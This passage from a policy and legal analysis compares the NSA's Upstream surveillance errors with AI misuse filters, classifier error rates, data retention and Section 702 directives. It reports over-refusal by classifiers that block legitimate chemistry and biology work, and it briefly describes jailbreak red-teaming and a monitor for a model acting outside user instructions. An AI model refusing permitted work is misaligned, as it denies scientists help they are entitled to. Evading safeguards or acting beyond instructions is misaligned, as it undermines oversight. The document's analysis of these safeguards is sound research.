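The remaining 1,459 bundles needed closer study before the NSA judged them foreign. So the active user was not a target in at least half the bundles.

The estimate for active users in the United States is slightly too low. Seventeen out of 5,081 is 0.33 per cent, but the court rounded this down to 0.3 per cent before multiplying. Without the rounding, the range would be about 8,600 to 9,300 a year.

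Ten of those 17 bundles contained at least one purely domestic message. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate for the six months:

10 ÷ 50,440 × 13,256,067 ≈ 2,628 bundles

Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965. Doubling that range to cover a full year gives the court's figure of roughly 2,000 to 10,000 bundles containing a purely domestic message that was not to, from or about a target.

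Domestic communications were harder to count among the single messages. Analysts had stopped reviewing a transaction once they saw that it held only one message, so nobody had checked whether any of the 45,359 single messages were domestic. When the court asked about them, the NSA replied that a single message should be no more likely to be domestic than a bundle was to contain a domestic message. The court used that assurance to calculate an upper limit on how many were domestic.

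Share of bundles with a domestic message: 10 ÷ 5,081 ≈ 0.197 per cent

Single messages in six months: 90 per cent of 13.25 million ≈ 11,925,000

Possible domestic messages in six months: 0.197 per cent of 11,925,000 ≈ 23,500

The court rounded the last figure down to 23,000 and doubled it to get "as many as 46,000" a year. Without the rounding, the result is close to 47,000. Adding the upper figure for bundles brings the total to about 56,000, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the transactions the NSA collected in a year.

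The 46,000 figure is a rough ceiling, though people often quote it as a count or a firm maximum. It depends on the NSA's untested assurance about single messages, and it uses the middle estimate from those ten cases without accounting for the uncertainty around it. With the top of the NSA's range, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 89,000. The true number could also be far lower, since the NSA expected a smaller share of single messages to be domestic than the calculation uses.

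The estimate also doesn't show how many people were affected. Nine of the ten domestic cases came from one American's account, and many of the messages in them were duplicates. In each of these nine bundles, two messages contained a selector and three were purely domestic. Since the sample included about one transaction in 263, nine cases suggest that the NSA held about 2,400 similar bundles from that account. The tenth case came from another American, whose bundle included a message from a target, a message he seemed to have sent to himself, and one that apparently came from an associate.

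The 224 bundles with an unknown active user make the estimate for bundles less certain. The NSA argued that it could reasonably presume they contained no domestic messages. The court accepted that the number was probably small but would not assume it was zero. If ten of those 224 had contained domestic messages, the estimate would have doubled.

The sample covered only what remained in the database on 14 July, so it also left out anything the NSA had already deleted, as the government explained in a follow-up filing, *Govt Letter to FISC with Additional Information re 702* (2011). This does not bias the results for the stored transactions. But if the NSA had found and deleted some domestic messages before then, the devices originally collected more of them than the sample suggests.

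PRISM's widely quoted 91 per cent share of Section 702 internet collection comes from the totals in the same exercise. The journalist Charlie Savage (2017), in *Don’t cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers*, urged specialists to stop using it. One reason for caution is that PRISM's total is a count of individual communications, while Upstream's is a count of transactions, a tenth of which were bundles.

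The court also estimated that the NSA collected tens of thousands of messages a year from Americans, or people in the United States, who had little or no connection to a target. Some of these messages did not count as purely domestic because they had a foreigner at the other end. As an illustration, the court supposed that 1 per cent of the 1.3 million bundles from non-targets abroad contained one such message, which alone would come to 13,000 a year.

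### How "abouts" collection ended

After the court's 2011 ruling, the NSA restricted access to the riskiest transactions but continued "abouts" collection. Savage (2017) wrote in *Some newly declass'd FISA Court stuff from the 2011 Bates MCT/702 case* that the new rules did not work as the court intended because the NSA never properly put them into practice. One safeguard barred analysts from using an American's name or email address to search Upstream data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, wrote in its *APA Comments* that the NSA had repeatedly failed to comply with its safeguards.

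In spring 2017 the NSA stopped "abouts" collection. Savage expected this to cut the number of bundles significantly, because a passing mention of a selector would no longer bring in the whole bundle. The NSA could still collect a bundle if it contained a message to or from the target.

Three years earlier, the oversight board had thought that ending the practice would make the NSA miss a significant part of its targets' own messages. By 2017, either the equipment had improved or the agency had decided to accept the loss. If it accepted the loss, the apparent technical limit was partly a choice about how much intelligence to give up to collect fewer unrelated messages.

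The NSA had stopped voluntarily, so it could have resumed. In 2023 the oversight board urged Congress to ban a restart, according to the Brennan Center (2023), a law and policy institute. Congress did so in the 2024 law that renewed Section 702. The ban did not address every concern about Upstream. The board's 2023 report had also listed the "NSA's new approach to upstream collection" among the programme's significant privacy risks, as quoted in Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023).

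Outsiders cannot tell how well the filters work today. EPIC is suing for the release of a FISC opinion that it says identifies "major compliance problems" with Section 702. Those problems may or may not involve Upstream.

### Why better targeting would not have fixed it

The NSA applied the same targeting rules to PRISM and Upstream. If an analyst sent a target's email address to the target's email company under PRISM and to a network company under Upstream, only the equipment on the cable would also collect strangers' messages that mentioned the address, and bundles of mail belonging to other people. The analyst's decision was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

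Upstream's characteristic errors came from what it collected and where. It collected whole transactions, which could contain several messages, so one matching message brought unrelated ones with it. It also collected them partway along their route, where the equipment could mistake a domestic message for an international one. More careful analysts could have reduced the 0.4 per cent of selectors that were wrongly chosen, but they could not have stopped a correct selector from bringing in an American's unrelated email.

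People were still responsible, because officials chose to collect from the cables, engineers designed the devices, and the NSA continued "abouts" collection for years after the court learned how broad it was. The agency's later failure to follow its handling rules was an ordinary lapse in compliance.

The government told the court in 2011 that domestic messages got through because its technical safeguards had failed. Judge Bates disagreed, because the devices were working as the NSA had set them up to work. He still accepted the targeting rules, because Section 702 prohibited the intentional collection of messages that the NSA knew were domestic when it collected them, and the equipment gave it no way of knowing. An agency could therefore comply with that part of the law while using a filter that could not recognise many domestic messages. The pressure to change had to come from the rules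 on handling messages it had already collected.

A company that monitors the use of its own AI model would avoid the routing problem, because each request reaches it directly from a customer's account. A cloud provider inspecting network traffic would not have that advantage. Both would still have to decide how much to report when something matches. If a developer responded to one suspicious request by handing over a whole conversation, or a month of the account's history, the government would receive unrelated material for the same reason it received Upstream's bundles. The risk is greatest with business customers. A company that builds a medical or legal app on someone else's model may send thousands of people's questions through a single API account, and a report on that account could expose all of them because of what one person asked.

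## What a filter for dangerous AI use would have to detect

An Upstream device searched for an exact string that an analyst had already tied to a target. A dangerous request to an AI model has no distinctive format, and doctors, security engineers and novelists all ask about poisons and break-ins. A filter for dangerous users whom nobody yet suspects therefore has to check everyone's use of a service, relying on the meaning of their requests or on patterns in their use.

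Errors are also harder to define. In 2011 an NSA analyst could usually tell whether a stored message was domestic by reading it, but two biologists can read the same conversation about growing a virus and disagree about whether it is dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 safety report on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites, that its rules sometimes conflict with an expert's judgement. This happens because experts do not fully agree on how to treat dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends.

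### Matching accounts against a list

The simplest filter checks customers' names, payment details, IP addresses and device identifiers against a list of, for example, sanctioned companies or people the provider has already banned. It returns a match, a possible match or no match. This is the closest AI equivalent of an Upstream selector, because somebody must already suspect the people or companies on the list.

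A filter that checks customers against a list misses people mainly because they use false identities. Cloud providers already collect identifying details, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake many of them. For the few customers who rent enough hardware to train a leading model, they suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners. That would be far too slow and expensive for everyone who opens a chatbot account. The filter can also wrongly flag an innocent person who shares a name or an internet connection with someone on the list.

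An identity check cannot catch someone using a stolen account, because the account still belongs to a customer that passes the check, such as a bank. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some recent misuse involved credentials taken from business customers. It says such cases are difficult to detect without monitoring the traffic itself.

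### Measuring the work on rented chips

A cloud provider can also filter by how much computing a customer does and what kind of work it looks like. The amount is a simple product:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each × seconds of use × share of top speed achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 34 per cent of that speed, one chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a customer would need about 38,000 chips to reach the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26. Heim and colleagues, assuming the same period and percentage, estimate about 60,000. By either estimate, very few customers use enough chips to reach the threshold. A total calculated from a customer's chip count is only an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the chips among several.

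A cloud provider can look at power draw, traffic between machines and how steadily the chips run to find out what kind of work a customer's job involves. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level and exchanges little data with the outside internet. Researchers have trained programs to recognise such signatures, using hardware data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT, and the programs were 95 per cent accurate at telling ten types of AI model apart.

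The method would probably be less accurate in practice. The researchers mostly generated the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and a commercial data centre is much more varied. Customers with something to hide may also disguise their work, though this would probably slow it down. Heim and colleagues say that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, then following up where the declaration and the signature do not match or the program cannot classify the job confidently.

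Better accuracy would still not reveal a customer's purpose. A vaccine company and a weapons programme that trained similar biology models on the same number of chips would look alike. Small-scale misuse of an existing model would not stand out.

### Scoring the content

Only a misuse classifier examines what the user and the model write to each other. It outputs a score or a category, which the developer uses to block an answer or flag an account. Large developers run these classifiers in stages, because one good enough to judge difficult cases costs too much to run on every conversation.

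OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company filters conversations with a model it rates as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A fast program first sorts all conversations by topic. Anything related to biological and chemical risks or to cybersecurity goes to a second model, which compares the answer with a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

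Anthropic's filter begins with a probe, a small program that checks the internal numbers a model produces as it processes text, called activations, for patterns that tend to accompany harmful content. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together because an answer can look harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing required, compared with 23.7 per cent for the company's first version, so the extra computing is no longer much of an obstacle to scanning everyone.

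The first stage is designed to flag more traffic than is actually dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an intermediate version of Anthropic's system sent about 10 per cent of traffic to the second classifier. A government that received everything the first stage flagged would therefore get a very large amount of ordinary conversation.

False alarms mostly come from legitimate work that resembles dangerous work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. In such cases, a user who wants to cure people and one who wants to kill them may write identical requests.

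When a filter misses dangerous use, it is often because it checks only one exchange at a time. OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra includes users who combine individually acceptable steps across several sessions, accounts and products. To catch these users, a company has to keep some record of each person's conversations and link them.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. The share of flags that are correct is

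rs / (rs + f(1 − r))

where r is the proportion of conversations that are really dangerous, s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake.

Suppose that 100 out of a billion conversations with a model are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

Correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99

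False alarms: 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Share correct: 99 ÷ 1,000,099 ≈ 0.0099 per cent

Only about one in 10,100 flagged conversations is dangerous. Catching every dangerous conversation would add just one correct flag. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but they would have to fall to about one per ten million conversations before half the flags were correct.

A second stage would make a larger share of the flags correct, but how much larger depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it also caught 99 per cent of the dangerous conversations it received and wrongly passed on only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 98 correct flags and 1,000 false alarms would remain, or one correct flag in 11. But the harmless conversations that reach the second stage are those that most resemble dangerous ones. If it wrongly passed on 10 per cent of them, there would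 be 100,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

Counting repeated flags on one account has the same weakness. A toxicologist might set off the filter every working day.

People could check what the machines flag. Checking a million flags at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 people working full time for a year. A large company could afford that, and finding 99 real plots might well justify the expense. It would be harder to justify having strangers read a million innocent conversations.

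The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the flag triggers. If the model merely declines to answer, the user loses a few minutes, so a developer can reasonably accept thousands of mistakes to stop one attack. The same error rate is very hard to defend when a flag starts a police file.

### Published error rates

Nobody outside the companies can measure how their filters perform on live traffic, so the best evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic's first paper on its method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), includes tests on chemistry questions. OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent gives results for its second-stage monitor. OpenAI also reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the Astra model with its safeguards in place.

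| Filter | Tested on | Dangerous requests stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | Attempts to get round the model's safety training | About 95% of those that would otherwise have worked | – |
| Anthropic, first version | Live traffic | – | 0.38% of requests |
| Anthropic, first version | General chemistry questions | – | 1.50% |
| Anthropic, first version | Expert-level chemistry questions | – | 26.05% |
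| Anthropic, 2026 version | Live traffic | – | 0.05% of requests |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent's second stage | Deliberately difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 35.3% of flags were wrong |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | SecureBio's biology requests | 82.9% | 4.7% of harmless requests |

Anthropic's rate of 0.05 per cent is half the false-alarm rate in the illustration, but it would still produce about 500,000 flags in a billion conversations. If those flags included all 100 dangerous conversations, one flag in 5,000 would be correct.

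The errors also affect some users more than others, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic's first version stopped more than a quarter of the expert-level chemistry questions, about 17 times the rate for general ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests the problem will shrink. Until it does, a reporting rule based on such a filter would disproportionately affect scientists.

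In real traffic, the share of flags that are wrong would be much larger than OpenAI's 35.3 per cent, because dangerous requests are far rarer than in OpenAI's test. The company filled that test with borderline cases and with attacks that had beaten an earlier version.

SecureBio's test shows that catching more dangerous requests can make each refusal less reliable. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9 per cent and 4.7 per cent, respectively. If dangerous requests were rare, a refusal by Astra would be only about a quarter as likely to be correct as one by Sol. The test counts both the model's own refusals and blocks by the filters, so it does not measure the classifier alone.

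There is less evidence on misses. According to Anthropic, testers made 198,000 attempts to beat its 2026 system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked across all the test questions. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the company's bounty programme did find such methods against the intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A filter is therefore likely to miss skilled and patient attackers most often, and these are the attackers a security agency most wants to find.

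### Who reviews a flag, and how long the data stay

When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and, in some cases, have a person review it. The company can then add monitoring, restrict what the model will do for that user, invite the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or ban the account. The ChatGPT agent report says that reviewers include experts on biological threats and that the company may notify the police in extreme cases.

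OpenAI tested this process with two days of traffic from people it had recruited to attack the system. The process flagged all the active testers for human review, and staff banned them. The test is good evidence that the process can catch determined users within days, but it does not show how many innocent users would also be flagged.

Some business customers serve thousands of people through one API account. OpenAI also gives these customers the option of attaching an identifier for each end user to their requests, so that the company can act against one person without shutting down the whole app.

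The two companies now disagree about retention. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has kept all prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, including those from most business customers who had paid for a service that kept nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that state espionage and extortion campaigns may be detectable only across many requests. The company called the change "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

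By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log the reviewers cannot alter. For consumer accounts, Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so the score from a mistaken flag can remain for five years after the chat is deleted.

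OpenAI still offers eligible API customers zero data retention, which means it keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately. In August 2026 it announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across interactions while preserving zero retention. OpenAI had not yet published the technical details, so outsiders could not check the claim, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

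US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps images flagged as such material for staff to review, even for customers with zero retention. A law requiring reports of other dangerous uses could create more exceptions to zero retention.

### What encryption hides from a cloud provider

A cloud provider can see much less, partly by design. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compared the protections offered by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three encrypt stored data or let customers do so, and customers can hold the keys themselves. A provider without the key cannot read the files.

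Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a computer is working on it, because the computer normally has to decrypt it first. Confidential computing protects the data at this stage by running the work in an isolated part of the hardware that the provider cannot look into. Amazon's version gives its technicians only a limited set of maintenance commands, none of which can reach customers' data. Microsoft says it cannot read the data of customers who turn on confidential computing.

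If a customer downloads a published model and runs it this way on rented machines, the provider still has its billing and power records but cannot see the prompts. Encryption therefore has little effect on account matching and compute thresholds, but it rules out a misuse classifier unless the customer agrees to run one.

When customers do not use confidential computing, contracts are part of what keeps cloud providers from looking at their data. According to Heim and colleagues, these contracts bar providers from doing so without the customer's permission unless they need to keep the system running or the law compels them.

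When businesses use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies, but the cloud company holds the retained prompts. An investigator looking for those prompts might then turn to the cloud provider instead of the developer.

### Monitoring that reveals less

The least intrusive way to learn about AI use without reading individual conversations is aggregate analysis, in which software sorts conversations into topics and reports only totals. Anthropic has a tool of this kind, Clio, which its *Data Handling & Retention* describes as analysing usage patterns while protecting user data. Totals could help people defend networks by showing that questions about a certain software flaw had doubled in a week, but the totals could not identify who was asking. If the software also left out very small groups to protect privacy, one person planning an attack would not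 appear in the results.

Attested compute accounting applies the same idea to chips. It would use confidential computing to give a regulator a signed statement of, for example, how many operations a job used. Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary protected area. But according to Heim and colleagues, work on proving how much compute a training run used is less developed than work on auditing finished models. The statement would not show what the model was for or what computing the customer did elsewhere.

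A third design leaves the monitoring data with the customer. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026, a business can store its records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the business, whose staff review them. Anthropic says it is introducing the system in phases from autumn 2026. The design should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, but it would do little good if the customer itself were the attacker, because the warning would go to the people responsible.

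Removing human readers also makes mistakes harder to correct. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the unsolved problems of safety checks that rely on encryption and confidential computing. OpenAI already has a similar problem with a separate monitor, which watches for Astra itself acting outside a user's instructions. Because of its privacy commitments, the company cannot always explain in detail why the monitor stopped a conversation. Someone who cannot find out what triggered a flag will struggle to show that it was wrong.

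### Whether feedback can fix the errors

Defenders of AI monitoring can reply, with good evidence, that developers already run these filters voluntarily and keep improving them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions, though virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked for most users.

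The NSA had no feedback on Upstream's filters comparable to what AI developers get on theirs. People didn't notice when the equipment scanned their email, so they could not complain, and the NSA produced the 2011 sample only after a court inquiry. AI users know at once when a filter blocks their question. Developers also pay outsiders to look for dangerous requests that get through, so they learn about misses as well as false alarms.

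This feedback depends on users seeing the result. If a filter reported users to an agency without their knowledge, they could not object, and the developer would learn whether a report was correct only if the agency told it.

A reporting law would also need a different trigger from the one Anthropic uses to block requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it considers very likely harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. When it released Fable 5.1, it chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model had become better at hacking. This is a sensible way to decide when to withhold an answer, but a law that used the same trigger for reports would send the government many conversations that the developer believed were innocent.

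## Which companies can be compelled to help

The government can already issue directives under Section 702, and the definition of the companies that must obey them probably covers most large AI providers. A law requiring AI companies to report dangerous users, by contrast, would be new.

### What a directive demands

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence issue directives, and a judge reviews one only if the company challenges it or refuses to comply. Otherwise, the only judicial check is the court's approval of the yearly certification.

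The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive* (2022) quotes one directive. The directive required the company to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, while protecting the collection's secrecy and interfering as little as possible with the target's service. The company's subsidiaries, employees and agents had to comply too. The directive listed no targets. The government would send selectors "from time to time", so the company could not tell from the directive whose messages it would have to deliver, or how many.

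A company that objects can petition the FISC. If the objection has a serious legal basis, a judge gives it a full review and must rule within 30 days of receiving the case. The judge can change or cancel the directive only if it falls outside Section 702 or is otherwise unlawful, not because it is unwise or bad for business.

The deadline can also keep an independent adviser out of the case. The FISC is supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new legal question, unless it finds a reason not to. In 2022 the judge declined to appoint one, finding that the company already had capable lawyers and that an adviser could not have done the work in 30 days.

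A company can also refuse, as Yahoo did. The government then asks the court to compel it, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it still does not comply.

### Yahoo's refusal

In 2007 Yahoo received directives under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo refused to comply, and the government went to the FISC that November. The company argued mainly that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, according to ODNI (2014).

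The government replied that Yahoo had no standing, or legal right, to bring a claim on its customers' behalf. Yahoo's lawyers, quoted in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*, later pointed out that when individuals sued over Section 702, the government argued nearly the opposite, that only the provider could bring a challenge. If the government had won both arguments, nobody could have contested the surveillance.

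On 25 April 2008 the FISC ordered Yahoo to comply. It held that this kind of foreign-intelligence collection did not require a warrant and that the government's procedures adequately protected Americans. Yahoo's lawyers could not read the ruling until 29 April, and even then could not take notes. They recalled on the website of their firm, ZwillGen, that they received a copy on 5 May and that the government demanded an answer the same day.

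Yahoo wanted to wait for its appeal. On 9 May the government asked the court to hold it in contempt and fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. After n weeks, the total would have been:

7 × $250,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The fines threatened against Yahoo would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. After twelve weeks, they would have equaled the company's 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion, as the NZ Herald reported. The court refused to let Yahoo delay compliance, and the company began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

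The Justice Department later said it had sought penalties only after Yahoo lost in court and then disobeyed the order. That is a reasonable defence of using contempt, since any litigant who ignores a court order risks it. But the fines were so large that Yahoo had to start helping before the appeal court could decide whether the directives were lawful.

In August 2008, the Court of Review accepted that Yahoo could argue on its customers' behalf but rejected its argument. The government had filed briefs and evidence that Yahoo could not see, including an earlier FISC decision on the procedures behind the directives.

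With the court's permission, the government showed documents from the Yahoo case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by the ABA Journal. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013. Under this precedent, a model developer that resisted a directive could argue for its users' rights, but would probably have to hand over their conversations in the meantime.

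### Who counted as a provider

Yahoo had little chance of arguing that it was the wrong kind of company to compel, because it ran an email service. Other businesses depend more on the definition of "electronic communication service provider" (ECSP), which Congress set out in five parts in 2008.

| Category | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications carrier | Companies that sell telecommunications services |
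| Electronic communication service | Services that let users send or receive communications |
| Remote computing service | Companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public over a network |
| Other communication service provider | Communication companies with access to messages in transit or in storage |
| Staff and agents | Officers, employees and agents of any of the above |

Congress borrowed the first three categories from older communications laws and added the fourth to cover companies those laws had missed. The government relied on the fourth category when a provider challenged a directive in 2022.

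### The service that fell outside the definition

The government has blacked out the name of that company and most of the details of its business. The company accepted that it was an ECSP for some of its services but denied it for others. Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed to consider the disputed service on its own. He explained that a company that offers email provides a communication service when it handles email, but not necessarily when it sells something else.

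Contreras first held that the disputed service did not give users the ability to send or receive communications. Other courts had found that internet providers, social-media platforms and a cruise line that gave its passengers Wi-Fi did give users that ability. Most courts had held that a phone did not, because it only lets its owner use somebody else's network. Contreras thought the disputed service was more like the phone.

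The government then argued that the company was an "other communication service provider". Contreras replied that such a company still had to provide a communication service similar to those in the first three categories, and that this one did not. He also found that the company lacked the necessary access to communications. The government said it needed the company's help to obtain "critical foreign intelligence". Contreras wrote that if the government wanted the law to reach further, "its recourse is with Congress."

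The Court of Review upheld his decision in 2023. According to a passage quoted by emptywheel (2023), a blog on national-security law, the definitions of the first three categories all depend on a type of service. This supports judging each of a company's services separately instead of putting the whole business in one category.

In April 2024 the *New York Times* reported that the case concerned data centres for cloud computing. Senator Mark Warner nearly confirmed this by describing the case to the Senate while discussing data centres where network traffic comes together. The type of service remained officially secret. In a letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), 25 civil-liberties groups urged the government to declassify it, arguing that any foreign target who might react to the news had already had the chance.

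The ruling probably did not free cloud providers from directives. The government never argued that the disputed service was a remote computing service, so Contreras did not consider that category. The government's omission would be strange if the company had been renting out processing power to the public, which is almost exactly what the category describes. The company may instead have supplied space, electricity and connections for machines that its customers owned. This is a guess because of the redactions, but if it is right, the ruling protected data-centre operators and did not change the legal position of cloud providers.

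### What Congress added in 2024

The government took Contreras's advice. The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 expanded the list of companies that can be compelled to help, adding any other service provider with access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. These companies don't have to provide a communication service or have access to the messages themselves. Congress also added "custodians" to the existing category that covers providers' staff and agents.

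The law made four exceptions to the new category, none of which would cover an AI company. The Congressional Research Service lists them as public accommodation facilities (such as hotels), dwellings, community facilities and food service establishments.

According to the civil-liberties groups, the new wording could cover almost any American business, since most provide some kind of service and have phones, computers or Wi-Fi routers. Many of these businesses could not pick out one person's messages, so they might have to give NSA staff direct access to their equipment. The groups said the government could have added data centres to the list, but chose much broader language to hide which kind of company it wanted to include.

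The Senate Intelligence Committee responded with a statement of intent, the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), printed in the Congressional Record. The committee said the government would use the new definition only for the type of provider in the court case, and described the number of companies it had in mind as "extremely small". The Justice Department promised Congress a classified list of these companies and a report every six months. The government still could not target anyone inside the United States.

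These assurances make it less likely that the NSA will send a directive to a gym or a law firm, and the reports would give Congress a chance to object if it did. But the limit is not in the statute, so a later administration could abandon the promise, and a court could follow the plain words of the law rather than a committee's explanation of them.

Warner admitted that the wording "could have been drafted better" but asked the Senate to pass it because changing the bill would have meant missing the renewal deadline. He promised to try to narrow it later. A proposal for the 2025 intelligence bill, reproduced by Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, would have limited the new category to companies providing the type of service at issue in the case. It would have required the government to summarize that service in each directive, so that the recipient could check whether it qualified, and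 to send the directive to the FISC within seven days.

The proposal did not become law. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described the broad definition as current, and a later Senate bill, S.3893, also proposed narrowing it.

### How the definition applies to AI companies

No published ruling applies the definition to a company that offers an AI model, so this section relies on legal analysis. Under that analysis, whether a company is covered depends on the service it provides, not on whether it calls itself a developer or a cloud provider.

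| Category | Developer's chat service | Developer's API | Cloud provider hosting either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications carrier | No | No | Only for any telecommunications service it sells |
| Electronic communication service | Doubtful, unless users can message each other | Doubtful | Yes for email or messaging, doubtful for hosting |
| Remote computing service | Probably | Probably, if open to the public | Almost certainly |
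| Other communication service provider | Possibly | Likely, if open only to certain customers | Likely, if open only to certain customers |
| Access to equipment (added in 2024) | Yes on the wording, but outside Congress's stated purpose | Yes on the wording, but outside Congress's stated purpose | Yes on the wording, and closer to the stated purpose if it runs data centres |

The category for staff and agents adds nothing separate, since it applies to the people working for any company that already qualifies.

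A prompt counts as an electronic communication. The statutory definition includes "any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data" and does not require that a human read it. But the developer receives the prompt, and receiving a message does not make a company a communication service provider, just as a shop does not become an email provider when a customer writes to it. A feature that let several people talk in one chat would make the developer a communication service provider for that feature. A court has held that Airbnb, the home-rental company, provided a communication service by letting its users message each other.

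Remote computing is a better fit, because a chat service takes in the user's text, processes it on the company's machines, returns the result and often stores the conversation. The developer could reply that it is selling answers from its own product, not processing its customers' data for them. Every interactive website processes what visitors type, and Congress presumably did not mean to include them all. This reply would be fairly persuasive when a user asks a trivia question, but much less so when a user uploads a spreadsheet for analysis.

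The same reasoning applies to an API that anyone can sign up for. Some developers reserve certain models for approved customers, which makes it harder to say that they serve "the public". They might still be compelled to help. Contreras thought a business that sells computer storage or processing only to particular types of customers would probably count as an "other communication service provider".

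Cloud providers have the weakest argument against being compelled to help, because their main business is renting storage and processing to the public. But if a customer uses confidential computing, the provider may have only data it cannot read. The directive's wording does not make clear whether "assistance" includes redesigning a product so that the government can read that data.

If the cloud provider holds readable prompts, the government might send the provider a directive without telling the developer, much as Upstream bypassed email companies.

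A developer that successfully argued it was neither a communication service nor a remote computing service would be harder to compel under the original categories. The disadvantage for the developer is that it would also be freer to give conversations to the government voluntarily, because the law that defines those services restricts them from disclosing customers' communications and lets customers sue over violations. That law does allow communication services to disclose messages in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury.

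### What a directive could and could not obtain

Suppose the NSA learns that an engineer in a foreign weapons programme has opened a chatbot account with a known email address. If the chatbot's developer is under a directive, the agency could send it the address as a selector. The developer would then have to hand over the engineer's stored prompts, the model's answers and any uploaded files, as well as new exchanges while the collection continued. This would be an ordinary use of PRISM with a different kind of account.

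It would probably pick up fewer Americans than email collection does, since most conversations with a model involve only one person. An American's words could still appear if the engineer pasted in an email from one and asked for a translation.

The engineer would be harder to find if he used another company's app built on the developer's API. The developer might see only the app company's account and never receive the email address. The government would probably have to start with the app company, which might also qualify as a remote computing service.

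A directive could not create a general duty to screen users, because a company only has to help collect information linked to the selectors it receives, and a question about nerve agents is not a selector. The government also could not ask a developer to search everyone's prompts for mentions of a target's email address, because that would revive the banned "abouts" collection. A directive compels help with collecting intelligence, so it would be a poor legal basis for ordering a company to refuse service to suspicious customers or check their identities.

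The government's best counterargument is that Upstream already searched the traffic of people who were not targets. It could argue that screening prompts is just another way to find a target's messages. That argument would be plausible if a developer had to check many accounts for an identifier already linked to a target, but much weaker if the search was what first identified the target.

Some cases fall between these two. A foreign hacking group might reuse a distinctive piece of attack code, and a search for that code would find the group's prompts. The code identifies a known group, but it is also part of the content, and a security researcher studying the group might paste the same code into a model. There is no published ruling on whether the government could use such code to select AI prompts.

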